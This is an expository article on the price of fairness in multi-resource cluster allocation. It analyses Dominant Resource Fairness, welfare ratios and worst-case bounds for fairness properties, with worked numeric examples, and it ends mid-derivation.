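# The price of fairness in multi-resource allocation: how much total welfare fair sharing rules give up

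## Sharing several resources among users with different needs

Multi-resource allocation is the problem of dividing several kinds of resource among users who need them in different proportions. The standard case is a computing cluster with a fixed stock of processors (CPUs) and memory, where some users' jobs need mostly processors and others need mostly memory. To produce the largest total benefit, or welfare, the operator would favour the users whose jobs fit the stock best. Fairness requires keeping some resources for the other users, which can reduce the total. The price of fairness measures this reduction as the highest total welfare that any division of the resources can produce, divided by the highest total that a fair division can produce.

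*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed the sharing rule that later work treats as the benchmark. Hadoop, then one of the most widely used cluster systems, divided its machines into "slots", fixed bundles of processor and memory, and shared out the slots as if they were a single resource. The slides for the paper's conference talk, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, plot task sizes on a 2,000-node Hadoop cluster at Facebook in October 2010. Most tasks needed about 2 CPUs and 2 GB of memory, but some were processor-heavy and others memory-heavy, so slots of any single size wasted some processor capacity or memory.

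Also in 2011, Bertsimas and colleagues introduced the price of fairness in operations research. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues developed the idea independently in *The efficiency of fair division*, which deals with dividing goods and chores and first appeared in 2009. They assume that a player values two pieces of cake at the sum of their separate values. This assumption fails for cluster users, because a job that needs 4 GB for every CPU gains nothing from a CPU without memory. Clusters therefore needed their own analysis. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) supplied much of it in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, and the model below is essentially theirs.

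### The model

Ghodsi and colleagues used the example of a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory, shared by two users. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of user 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Several later papers have kept these numbers.

CPUs and memory are measured in different units, so the model first converts each user's needs into fractions of the total supply. A task of user 1 takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, and a task of user 2 takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory. A user's *dominant resource* is the one they need the largest fraction of, which is memory for user 1 and CPU for user 2. Dividing each user's fractions by the largest of them gives the *normalised demand vector*. With CPU written first, the vectors are (1/2, 1) for user 1 and (1, 1/6) for user 2. The vector keeps only the proportions between a user's needs, so a user whose tasks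 took twice as much of every resource would have the same vector.

In general there are $n$ users and $m$ resources, and $d_{ir}$ stands for user $i$'s normalised demand for resource $r$. An allocation gives user $i$ a fraction $A_{ir}$ of resource $r$, and it is *feasible* if the fractions of each resource add up to at most 1. Tasks as well as resources are divisible, so a user can run 1.8 tasks and get 1.8 tasks' worth of benefit. User $i$'s utility is

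$$u_i = \min_r \frac{A_{ir}}{d_{ir}}.$$

Economists call this fixed-proportion utility "Leontief utility." The resource a user has least of, relative to need, limits the user's utility, and extra units of the others add nothing. Suppose user 1 receives half of every resource. The CPUs would support a utility of 1, but the memory supports only 1/2, so the utility is 1/2 and half of the user's CPUs sit idle. Because the largest entry of every demand vector is 1, utility equals the fraction of the dominant resource that the user receives and can use. That fraction is the user's *dominant share*.

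Giving users units they cannot use is pointless, so the literature mostly covers allocations in which each user receives resources in exactly the proportions of their demand vector. A single number, the dominant share $x_i$, then determines user $i$'s whole allocation, which is $x_i d_{ir}$ of each resource $r$. An allocation is feasible when $\sum_i x_i d_{ir} \le 1$ for every resource $r$.

### Dominant resource fairness

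Dominant resource fairness (DRF), the rule of Ghodsi and colleagues, gives every user the same dominant share and makes that share as large as the supplies allow. Formally, it maximises $x$ subject to $x \sum_i d_{ir} \le 1$ for every resource. The sum $\sum_i d_{ir}$ is the load on resource $r$, meaning the amount of it that the users would take if each had a dominant share of 1. Only the resource with the heaviest load can bind. Writing $L$ for the heaviest load,

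$$x = \frac{1}{L}, \qquad L = \max_r \sum_i d_{ir}.$$

In the example, the load on CPU is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 and the load on memory is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6, so $L$ is 3/2 and each user gets a dominant share of 2/3. User 1 gets 12 GB and 3 CPUs, enough for three tasks, and user 2 gets 2 GB and 6 CPUs, enough for two. This allocation uses all the CPUs and leaves 4 GB of memory idle. User 1 could use that memory only with more CPUs, which would have to come from user 2.

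Ghodsi and colleagues argued for DRF on the strength of the properties it has, four of which recur throughout the literature.

*Sharing incentive* (SI) holds when every user gets at least the utility of a 1/n share of every resource. Ghodsi and colleagues explain in their slides that nobody should do worse in the shared cluster than in a private one with 1/n of the resources. An equal split is worth exactly 1/n to any user because the largest normalised demand is 1, so SI requires every dominant share to be at least 1/n. DRF satisfies SI because $L$ is a sum of $n$ numbers, each at most 1, so $L$ is at most $n$ and each user's dominant share, $1/L$, is at least $1/n$.

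*Envy-freeness* (EF) holds when no user would prefer another user's bundle. Under DRF, no other user holds more than $1/L$ of any resource, including my dominant one, so no other bundle can be worth more than $1/L$ to me.

*Pareto optimality* (PO) means that no user can be made better off without making another worse off. DRF uses up the resource with the heaviest load, so if every user needs some of that resource, no user can gain unless another gives some up.

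*Strategyproofness* (SP), or truthfulness, holds when no user can gain by misreporting its demand vector. Ghodsi and colleagues give a practical example of the problem, in which a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could promise a certain level of utilisation, and users met the target by running loops that did nothing. Parkes and colleagues prove that DRF is truthful as follows. Suppose a user lies and the common share changes from $x$ to $x'$. If $x'$ is no larger than $x$, the liar receives at most $x'$ of its true dominant resource and gains nothing. If $x'$ is larger, everyone else takes more than before of some resource that ran out under the honest report. This leaves less of that resource for the liar, who needed all of its old amount to reach its old utility.

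The arguments for PO and SP assume that every demand is positive, and allowing zeros can change the allocation sharply. Parkes and colleagues consider one user with demands (1, ε) and two users with demands (ε, 1), where ε is tiny. DRF gives each user a dominant share of about 1/2 and leaves about half of resource 1 unused. If ε is exactly zero, the first user doesn't need resource 2, the only resource that has run out. A natural extension of DRF then continues for another round and gives that user all of resource 1. The dominant shares jump from about (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1/2, 1/2), although the demands have barely changed. Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, avoid this jump by assuming positive demands throughout and treating any zero as the limit of ever smaller positive numbers. Zeros below have the same meaning.

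### The allocation with the highest total welfare

*Social welfare* is the sum of the users' utilities, which here are their dominant shares. Parkes and colleagues point out that adding utilities requires them to be comparable between users. SI, EF, PO and SP don't require this assumption because they depend only on which bundles each user prefers. Multiplying one user's utility by 3 leaves those preferences unchanged but changes the sum. Here the normalisation makes utilities comparable by counting sole use of the whole cluster as 1 for every user. This is a natural convention, but a different one, such as counting finished tasks, would weight the users differently.

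Given the convention, finding the *welfare optimum* is a linear program:

$$\max \sum_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i d_{ir} \le 1 \ \text{for every } r, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The welfare maximization has no fairness condition. For the two users in the example, the CPU constraint is $x_1/2 + x_2 \le 1$ and the memory constraint is $x_1 + x_2/6 \le 1$. Both hold with equality at $x_1 = 10/11$ and $x_2 = 6/11$, where welfare is 16/11, or about 1.455. Multiplying the CPU constraint by 10/11 and the memory constraint by 6/11, then adding them, gives $x_1 + x_2 \le 16/11$, so no allocation has higher welfare.

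DRF produces total welfare of 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, or about 1.333. The optimum is 12/11 times as large, so DRF gives up one twelfth of the available welfare. DRF leaves some memory idle, and user 1 could use it with more CPUs. Moving some CPUs from user 2 to user 1 would lower user 2's dominant share but raise user 1's by more, because user 1 needs only half a unit of CPU for each unit of dominant share.

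In this example, DRF loses that twelfth of the welfare because it requires equal dominant shares, which neither SI nor EF requires. The optimal allocation already satisfies both conditions. It satisfies SI because the users get utilities of 10/11 and 6/11, both above the required 1/2. It also satisfies EF, because neither user would gain by swapping bundles. User 1 holds 5/11 of the CPUs and 10/11 of the memory, and user 2 holds 6/11 of the CPUs and 1/11 of the memory. With user 2's bundle, user 1 would have too little memory and a utility of only 1/11. With user 1's bundle, user 2 would have 5/11 of the CPUs and a utility of 5/11, slightly less than the 6/11 it has.

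Ghodsi and colleagues considered this allocation when they argued for DRF. Their slides compare DRF with a market in which each user starts with 1/n of every resource and then trades. For these two users, the market ends at dominant shares of 91% and 55%, which are 10/11 and 6/11. They objected that users can game the market. If user 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, its reported vector becomes (1, 1/3), and the market outcome moves to 80% for user 1 and 60% for user 2. These shares, 4/5 and 3/5, are also the welfare-maximising allocation for the reported vectors. User 2 has raised its share of the CPUs from 6/11 to 3/5 by asking for memory it doesn't need. Under DRF, the same lie raises the load on memory from 7/6 to 4/3, which is still below the load on CPU, so the common share stays at 2/3.

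### Three ratios

A rule, the best allocation and the best fair allocation can be compared in several ways, but two users are too few to tell these comparisons apart. To the same cluster we therefore add a third user, whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 2 GB. Each task uses 1/9 of each resource, so the user's normalised vector is (1, 1).

Adding user 3 leaves the welfare optimum at 16/11, and user 3 gets nothing. The multipliers 10/11 and 6/11 measure how much welfare the first two users get from a unit of CPU and a unit of memory. Each unit of dominant share for user 3 uses one unit of both CPU and memory, which lowers the first two users' welfare by 16/11 and adds only 1 for user 3, so the total falls by 5/11.

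That violates SI, which with three users requires a dominant share of at least 1/3 for each. Giving user 3 exactly 1/3 lowers the total by 5/33, to 43/33. The first two users divide the remaining two thirds of each resource as before, with dominant shares of 20/33 and 12/33, both above the floor of 11/33. This allocation is also EF, so 43/33 is the *fair optimum*, the highest welfare of any allocation that is SI and EF. Under DRF, the loads are 5/2 on CPU and 13/6 on memory, so each user gets a dominant share of 2/5 and welfare is 6/5.

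| | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare optimum | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 |
| Fair optimum | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 | 43/33 ≈ 1.303 |
| Welfare under DRF | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| Welfare optimum ÷ DRF | 12/11 ≈ 1.091 | 40/33 ≈ 1.212 |
| Welfare optimum ÷ fair optimum | 1 | 48/43 ≈ 1.116 |
| Fair optimum ÷ DRF | 12/11 ≈ 1.091 | 215/198 ≈ 1.086 |

The last three rows of the table give the three ratios for particular users. As a general measure, each ratio is defined by its worst case over all possible demand vectors.

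The *welfare ratio* of a rule is the welfare optimum divided by the welfare the rule produces. It counts all the welfare lost under the rule, including losses that no fair rule could avoid. Parkes and colleagues, who call it the approximation ratio, proved that for DRF it can come arbitrarily close to $m$, the number of resources.

The *price of fairness* is the maximum welfare divided by the highest welfare of any allocation that meets the stated fairness conditions. It does not depend on a particular allocation rule. Caragiannis and colleagues defined it using the most efficient fair allocation because they wanted to know how much efficiency fairness itself rules out, and whether a given fair allocation could be improved while staying fair. The price of SI alone may differ from the price of SI and EF together. Some authors instead report the fraction of welfare lost. A loss of $\ell$ corresponds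 to a ratio of $1/(1-\ell)$, so a loss of one twelfth is a ratio of 12/11.

The *fair-ratio* of a rule is the fair optimum divided by the welfare the rule produces. Bei, Li and Luo (2022) introduced it in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* for systems that must satisfy SI and EF. Operators of these systems can't choose allocations that violate either requirement, so comparing a rule with such allocations is of no use to them.

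When the fairness conditions are SI and EF, the welfare ratio for any given set of users is the price of fairness multiplied by the fair-ratio. With three users, this gives 48/43 × 215/198 = 40/33. With two users, the price of fairness is 1, so the whole loss comes from DRF. Multiplying the worst-case price of fairness by a rule's worst-case fair-ratio gives an upper limit on the rule's worst welfare ratio. The actual worst ratio may be lower, because the demand vectors that maximize the price of fairness may not be the ones on which the rule falls furthest behind the fair optimum.

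The definition of the fair optimum cannot include truthfulness. As Bei and colleagues note, a single allocation can satisfy SI, EF and PO, but only a rule can satisfy SP, which concerns what would have happened under a different report. The fair optimum takes the demand vectors as known, so a rule that always selected it would be vulnerable to the same lie as before. When user 2 overstates its memory needs in the two-user example, the allocation of 4/5 and 3/5 is SI and EF for the reported vectors, so the rule would choose it and user 2 would gain. A truthful rule may therefore have a fair-ratio above 1 even if no other truthful rule has a lower one.

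## How DRF's loss depends on users, resources and demands

In the example cluster, DRF gave up 8.3% of the available welfare with two users and 17.5% with three. The largest possible loss depends on the number of users $n$, the number of resources $m$, and the heaviest load $L$, which is the users' total normalised demand for the busiest resource. Two inequalities together give an upper bound on DRF's welfare ratio in terms of these three quantities.

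### A bound from n, m and L

No allocation can produce welfare above $m$. A user with dominant share $x_i$ holds the amount $x_i$ of its dominant resource, so each unit of utility takes up a whole unit of some resource. The cluster has one unit of each of its $m$ resources, and therefore

$$\sum_i x_i \le m.$$

The busiest resource, $b$, imposes a separate ceiling. User $i$ holds the amount $d_{ib}x_i$ of it. Splitting each user's utility into that amount and the remainder gives

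$$\sum_i x_i = \sum_i d_{ib}\,x_i + \sum_i (1-d_{ib})\,x_i \le 1 + (n-L).$$

The sum of the $d_{ib}x_i$ is the total amount of $b$ handed out, which is at most 1. The remainders sum to at most $\sum_i(1-d_{ib}) = n-L$, because no $x_i$ exceeds 1.

DRF gives each of $n$ users the share $1/L$, so its welfare is exactly $n/L$. Dividing the lower of the two ceilings by this amount gives

$$\text{welfare ratio of DRF} \le \frac{L}{n}\,\min(m,\; 1+n-L).$$

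The bound exceeds the true ratio in all three of the following cases because it leaves out part of the competition for the less busy resource. For the two users of the example, $L$ is 3/2, the bound is 1.125 and the true ratio is 1.091. With the third user, $L$ is 5/2, the bound is 1.25 and the true ratio is 1.212. Lou and Luo illustrate DRF with three users whose demands are (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1). For these users, $L$ is 11/5, the bound is 1.32 and the true ratio is about 1.222.

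Even so, no better bound exists that uses only $n$, $m$ and $L$. Take $n \ge m$. Some resource must be dominant for at least $n/m$ users, so $L$ is at least $n/m$ rounded up to a whole number. For every $L$ from there to $n$, some set of users brings DRF's ratio as close to the bound as one likes:

- If $L \le n-m+1$, include one specialist for each resource, meaning a user who needs almost nothing else. These $m$ specialists can produce welfare $m$ by themselves. The other $n-m$ users can then have any demands that bring the heaviest load to $L$.
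- If $L > n-m+1$, choose a number $j$ of users, at most $m-1$, and give each a dominant resource that nobody else needs, plus a demand $\delta \le 1/j$ for the busiest resource. The other $n-j$ users need only the busiest resource, so $L = n-j+j\delta$. Serving the $j$ users in full leaves $1-j\delta$ of the busiest resource for the rest. Total welfare is then $j+1-j\delta$, which is $1+n-L$.

### What the mix of users does

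The quantity $L/n$ is the average user's normalised demand for the busiest resource, and it measures how much users compete with each other. When $L=n$, every user needs the busiest resource at the full rate, as in a group of identical generalists who need all resources equally. Any allocation then produces welfare of at most 1, and DRF produces exactly 1, so it loses nothing. DRF also loses nothing at the other extreme, $L=n/m$, which is possible only if every user is a pure specialist and each resource has the same number of specialists. It then gives every resource to users who turn each unit into a unit of welfare, so total welfare reaches its maximum of $m$.

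Between these extremes the bound rises and then falls. It equals $mL/n$ up to $L=n-m+1$, where the two ceilings meet, and $L(1+n-L)/n$ beyond that. The second expression is a parabola with its top at $L=(n+1)/2$. If $n \ge 2m-1$, the ceilings meet at or past the top of the parabola, so the bound is highest at the meeting point, where it equals

$$\frac{m(n-m+1)}{n} = m - \frac{m(m-1)}{n}.$$

With fewer users than $2m-1$, the highest value is the top of the parabola, $(n+1)^2/(4n)$.

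Parkes and colleagues give a family of users for which the ratio of optimal welfare to DRF welfare approaches $m(n-m+1)/n$. It has one specialist for each resource and $n-m$ generalists. The welfare optimum gives each specialist all of its resource and the generalists nothing, for a total of $m$. Under DRF, each resource carries a load of 1 from its specialist and $n-m$ from the generalists, so every user gets $1/(n-m+1)$ and total welfare is $n/(n-m+1)$.

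| Resources | Users | Specialists | Generalists | Welfare optimum | Welfare under DRF | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 97 | 3 | 1.02 | 2.94 |

With two resources and 100 users, DRF gives each user a share of 1/99. The 98 generalists together take 98/99 of both resources and produce 98/99 of a unit of welfare. The two specialists would produce twice that with the same resources. DRF could not give the generalists much less, since SI alone guarantees each of them 1/100.

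With $n$ users and $m$ resources, the ratio comes within $\delta$ of $m$ once $n$ reaches $m(m-1)/\delta$. For example, coming within 0.1 of $m$ takes 20 users with two resources, 60 with three and 120 with four.

More users do not by themselves make DRF worse. If every user in a cluster has an identical twin, both $n$ and $L$ double, and DRF's welfare stays at $n/L$. The welfare optimum also stays the same, because twins can simply split what one of them had. What matters is the mix. Suppose a fraction $g$ of the users are generalists and the rest are specialists, with equal numbers for each resource. The average demand for any one resource is then $g+(1-g)/m$, the optimum is still $m$, and the ratio works out as

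$$1+(m-1)\,g.$$

With two resources, DRF has a ratio of 1.5 when half the users are generalists, whether there are 4 users or 4,000. A larger population matters only because the share of generalists, $g$, can get closer to 1 while each resource still has one specialist.

Even a few specialists can make a large difference to DRF's loss. In the cluster with two specialists and 98 generalists, the ratio is 1.98. If the memory specialist becomes a generalist, the ratio falls to 1, because all 100 users now need CPU at the full rate and no allocation can achieve a total above 1. DRF's worst cases are therefore populations in which almost all users have the same needs, but a few could together use all the resources without competing with each other.

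The majority can also be specialists, as when 99 users need almost only memory and one needs almost only CPU. The heaviest load is again 99 and the ratio again 1.98. The loss here depends on how the rule handles very small demands. If the CPU user needs no memory at all, the extension of DRF that continues for another round after memory runs out gives that user all the remaining CPU, and the loss disappears. Parkes and colleagues illustrated this jump in the allocation, which occurs when a tiny demand becomes zero, with a three-user example of the same structure. Its ratio before the jump is 4/3, the worst possible for three users and two resources. In the family with generalists, all the resources run out at the same time, so nothing would be left for a further round and the loss remains even when the specialists' other demands are exactly zero.

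### Bounds that depend on the number of users alone

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011), which introduced the concept in operations research, gives bounds for a much wider class of problems. One motivating example was air traffic. Researchers had published many methods for minimising the total cost of flight delays, but most had gone unused, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off under them. The paper makes no assumption about the type or number of resources. It starts from the set of all utility combinations that the $n$ users can achieve together, and compares the highest total utility in that set with the total at a fair point.

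*Max-min fairness* makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, measuring each user's utility as a fraction of the most that user could get alone. When all demands are positive, DRF is max-min fair because it makes these fractions equal and is Pareto optimal. *Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the utilities. Moving from the proportionally fair allocation to any other never produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

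Bertsimas and colleagues report a relative loss, and they define it for the one allocation that a fairness scheme selects. In the terms used here, the result is the welfare ratio of a rule. For users with equal maximum utilities, their bounds on the loss and the corresponding ratios are:

| | Largest loss | Largest welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | $1-\dfrac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$ | $\dfrac{(n+1)^2}{4n}$ |
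| Proportional fairness | $1-\dfrac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}$ | $\dfrac{n}{2\sqrt n-1}$ |

The theorem requires that all users have the same maximum utility and that the set of achievable utilities is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable combinations is also achievable. The cluster model meets the first condition because normalisation sets each user's maximum utility to 1, and it meets the second because tasks are divisible and supply constraints are linear. Without convexity, no bound is possible even for two users. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with only three possible outcomes, whose utilities are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ε, ε). Max-min fairness selects the last, which has a total of 2ε against an optimum of 1, so the ratio of the optimum to the fair total grows without limit as ε shrinks.

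Their proof for max-min fairness uses the same upper limit on total utility as the one set by the busiest resource. Let $\varphi$ be the highest utility that all users can have at once. They draw a plane that touches the achievable set at that point and has the whole set on one side, then use it to show that total utility cannot exceed $n+1-1/\varphi$. In a cluster, the supply constraint of the busiest resource is such a plane and $\varphi$ is $1/L$, so the limit becomes $n+1-L$. Dividing this limit by the fair total, $n/L$, and choosing the worst $L$ gives a ratio of $(n+1)^2/(4n)$.

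This result is not capped at $m$, because a general problem need not have a fixed number of resources. The missing cap makes no difference up to $n=2m-1$. Beyond that, the general bound grows roughly as $n/4$, while the ratio in a cluster cannot exceed $m$. With 100 users and two resources, the general bound is 25.5, but the true worst case is 1.98.

Bertsimas and colleagues show that their max-min bound is exact with an example from communication networks. A line of $k$ links carries $k$ short flows, which each use a different link, and $k-1$ long flows, which each use every link. If links are resources and flows are users, the short flows are specialists and the long flows are generalists. Max-min fairness gives every flow a rate of $1/k$, for a total of $(2k-1)/k$, while the short flows alone could carry $k$. The ratio of the larger total to the max-min total is 4/3 for two links and 9/5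 for three, which matches the first row for each number of resources in the table of specialists and generalists. Parkes and colleagues' family extends this example by allowing any number of generalists.

The line network covers odd numbers of users. For even numbers, half the users can each have a resource of their own and need 1/n of a shared one, while the other half need only the shared one. With two users, the demands are (1, 1/2) and (0, 1). The load on the second resource is 3/2, so DRF gives each user a dominant share of 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The optimum gives the first user a dominant share of 1, which takes half of the second resource and leaves half for the second user. The total is then 3/2, and the ratio is 9/8, which equals the max-min bound for two users. The original two-user cluster has similar demands, (1, 1/2) and (1/6, 1) with memory written first. Removing user 2's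 small need for memory raises the ratio from 12/11 to 9/8, the worst possible value.

### Tighter bounds for proportional fairness

Proportional fairness loses less than max-min fairness in the worst case, and the difference grows with the number of users. To show that the bound can be reached, Bertsimas and colleagues use the same line of $k$ links with $k^2-k$ long flows, so that $n=k^2$. Proportional fairness gives each short flow $1/k$ and each long flow $1/k^2$, because a long flow uses capacity on every link. With three links and nine flows, the maximum total is 3 and proportional fairness achieves 5/3, a ratio of 1.8. DRF would give each of the nine flows 1/7, for a total of 9/7 and a ratio of 7/3.

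This construction works only when $n$ is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the exact worst case for every $n$. For two users, the largest loss is 6.7% (a ratio of 1.072), while the 2011 formula allows a loss of up to 8.6% (a ratio of 1.094).

The 2011 formula is too high for a technical reason. In the worst case a single constraint limits the users, and each user has a cost per unit of utility. The welfare optimum serves the cheapest users in full until the budget runs out, which may leave one user partly served. The derivation in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the 2011 formula in effect lets this user have one cost for the served part of its utility and a different cost for the unserved part. If $n$ is a perfect square, the budget runs out exactly between two users, and the formula is correct. Requiring a single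 cost gives the exact result. With $k$ equal to $\sqrt n$ rounded down and $n \ge 3$, the largest ratio is

$$\frac{nk}{n+k(k-1)} \ \text{ if } n\le k(k+1), \qquad \frac{n(k+1)}{n+k(k+1)} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A cluster with $m$ specialists, one for each resource, and $n-m$ generalists illustrates these expressions. Proportional fairness gives each specialist $m/n$ and each generalist $1/n$, so the welfare ratio is $mn/(n+m(m-1))$. For a given $n \ge 3$, this ratio is largest when $m$ is $\sqrt n$ rounded up or down, and its largest value is the exact bound. A mix of specialists and generalists is therefore the worst case for proportional fairness as well, although the number of specialists has to grow with the population. If $m$ stays fixed as the number of generalists grows, this ratio also rises towards $m$.

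| Users | Max-min fairness (exact) | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.094 | 1.072 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.217 | 1.200 |
| 4 | 1.563 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 1.800 | 1.440 | 1.429 |
| 6 | 2.042 | 1.539 | 1.500 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The growth down each column describes worst cases, and large populations need not behave that way. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, studied indivisible goods whose value to each user is an independent draw from one distribution. If very high draws are rare enough and the number of goods per user stays fixed, the relative loss from max-min fairness tends to zero as the number of users grows. With one good per user, the worst-off user receives roughly the value that a single draw exceeds with probability $(\ln n)/n$. For exponentially distributed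 values, that is about $\ln n-\ln\ln n$. The best of $n$ draws is about $\ln n$, so in a large enough market the worst-off user does nearly as well as anyone could expect to. The result depends heavily on independence, because it means that somebody nearly always values a given good highly and that different users want different goods. Generalists, by contrast, all want the same things. Users in the paper's model also add up the values of separate goods, which cluster users cannot do, so the result does not carry over directly to DRF.

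### When users' maximum utilities differ

Users' maximum utilities can differ when utility is measured in units other than dominant shares. Cao and colleagues mention kidney transplants, where the natural unit is quality-adjusted life years, and air traffic, where it is minutes of delay. A cluster operator might count finished tasks. In the example cluster, user 1 could run 4.5 tasks and user 2 could run 3 if each had the whole cluster to itself.

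Write $M_i$ for the most that user $i$ could get alone. DRF's allocation does not change, because it still gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum, but its welfare becomes $\sum_i M_i x_i$. Bertsimas and colleagues' general bound for max-min fairness multiplies the earlier ratio by the largest maximum over the average one:

$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n}\cdot\frac{\max_i M_i}{\frac1n\sum_i M_i}.$$

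For the two users of the example, this gives 9/8 × 4.5/3.75 = 1.35. Cao and colleagues replaced it with a bound that some problem reaches for every possible list of maxima. For two users with $M_2 \le M_1\le 2M_2$, their bound is

$$\frac{(M_1+2M_2)^2}{4M_2(M_1+M_2)},$$

which equals 9/8 when the maxima are equal and 1.225 for the example. DRF actually completes 5 tasks there, and the most the cluster could complete is 63/11, or about 5.73, a ratio of 1.145. The 2011 bound is already exact when more than half of the users share the largest maximum.

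The worst ratio over all possible maxima is $n$ for both max-min and proportional fairness. It can't be higher because both rules give every user at least $1/n$ of its maximum, and no allocation can give a user more than its maximum. The ratio comes arbitrarily close to $n$ when one user has a very large maximum, the other $n-1$ users have negligible ones, and all of them need the same resource. Nearly all the possible welfare then comes from the first user, who receives only $1/n$ of the resource. The 2011 max-min formula would allow a ratio as high as $(n+1)^2/4$, which for nine users is 25 instead of 9.

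This example needs only one resource and no specialists, so the bound of $m$ no longer holds without normalisation. In a cluster with two resources, DRF loses at most half the available welfare when welfare is measured in dominant shares. If welfare is measured in finished tasks instead, DRF can lose nearly all of it when one user's tasks are tiny and many other users' tasks are large.

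## Why sharing incentives, envy-freeness or truthfulness can each cost a factor of m

Parkes and colleagues proved that for every $\delta>0$, once the number of users is large enough, no rule that satisfies even one of SI, EF and SP can guarantee a welfare ratio below $m-\delta$. DRF satisfies all three, and its ratio never exceeds $m$. With enough users, a rule that keeps only one of these properties therefore has essentially no better worst-case guarantee than DRF, although it might do better on populations with many generalists and a few specialists, where DRF's worst losses occur.

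All three proofs use a population of $m$ specialists, one for each resource, and $n-m$ generalists. High welfare requires giving the specialists nearly everything, and each of the three properties prevents this in a different way.

### Sharing incentive

Let each specialist need one resource and nothing else. SI entitles each of the $n-m$ generalists to a dominant share of at least $1/n$. Together they take $(n-m)/n$ of every resource and leave $m/n$ of it for that resource's specialist. Total welfare is then

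$$\frac{n-m}{n} + m\cdot\frac{m}{n} = \frac{n-m+m^2}{n}.$$

No SI allocation does better, because raising one generalist's share takes the same amount away from each of the $m$ specialists. Without SI, the specialists alone could produce $m$. The price of SI for this population is therefore

$$\frac{mn}{n+m^2-m}.$$

With two resources and 100 users, the 98 generalists produce 0.98 in total and the two specialists produce 0.02 each, for a total of 1.02. The optimum is 2, so the price of SI is 1.96. DRF's ratio for the same users is 1.98, so almost all of its loss here is unavoidable under SI.

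Proportional fairness selects this allocation, so it achieves the highest welfare that SI permits for these users. The allocation is also envy-free. A specialist's bundle contains only one resource, so it is worthless to a generalist, and each specialist holds more of its own resource than anyone else does. Requiring EF as well as SI therefore does not reduce welfare any further here.

An SI allocation gives each of $n$ users a utility of at least $1/n$, so its welfare is at least 1. No allocation has welfare above $m$, so every SI rule has a welfare ratio of at most $m$, which matches the lower bound.

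For a fixed number of users, DRF gives a tighter upper bound on the price of SI. DRF's allocation satisfies SI, so the best SI allocation has at least as much welfare. For given $n$ and $m$, the worst-case price of SI therefore lies between the value for the specialists and generalists above and DRF's worst-case ratio, which is $m(n-m+1)/n$ when $n\ge 2m-1$.

| Resources | Users | Price of SI is at least | Price of SI is at most |
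|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.88 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.83 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.82 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 100 | 3.57 | 3.88 |

With two resources and 100 users, no SI rule can improve on DRF's guarantee by more than about 1%. But these limits don't rule out a much better rule when there are four resources and ten users.

EF and SP alone do not guarantee this upper bound, since a rule that leaves every resource idle satisfies both. Adding PO restores the bound. Bei and colleagues note that a rule that gives users resources in the proportions they need is PO exactly when it uses up at least one resource. Nobody needs more than one unit of that resource per unit of utility, so using it up produces welfare of at least 1. Every PO rule therefore has a ratio of at most $m$, whether or not it is fair.

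### Envy-freeness

The population that proves the bound for SI does not prove it for EF, because its welfare-maximizing allocation is already envy-free. With two resources, that allocation gives one specialist all the CPUs, the other all the memory and the generalists nothing. A generalist needs both resources, so it values each specialist's bundle at zero, the same as its own, and envies nobody. The specialists have no use for each other's bundles either, so the price of EF for this population is 1.

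Generalists start to envy specialists once the specialists' bundles contain a little of everything. Parkes and colleagues accordingly give each specialist a small demand $\varepsilon$ for every resource other than its own. Let $s$ be the largest dominant share of any specialist. That specialist holds at least $\varepsilon s$ of every resource, so a generalist would get a utility of $\varepsilon s$ from the bundle. Under EF, each generalist must already have that much. The generalists' total utility $G$ then satisfies

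$$(n-m)\,\varepsilon s \;\le\; G \;\le\; 1,$$

where the second inequality holds because a generalist takes as much of each resource as it gets in utility. It follows that $s$ is at most $1/((n-m)\varepsilon)$, and total welfare is limited to

$$G+ms \;\le\; 1+\frac{m}{(n-m)\,\varepsilon}.$$

Without EF, the $m$ specialists can share the cluster equally. Each resource then has to cover one full demand and $m-1$ demands of $\varepsilon$, so total welfare is $m/(1+(m-1)\varepsilon)$.

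For the ratio to approach $m$, the side demand $\varepsilon$ must shrink so that the optimum approaches $m$, while $n\varepsilon$ must grow without limit so that the welfare possible under EF falls to 1. Setting $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ meets both conditions.

The exact price of EF for this population follows from the best envy-free allocation, which gives every specialist $s$ and every generalist exactly $\varepsilon s$. Each resource runs out when $s\,(1+(n-1)\varepsilon)=1$, and the price is

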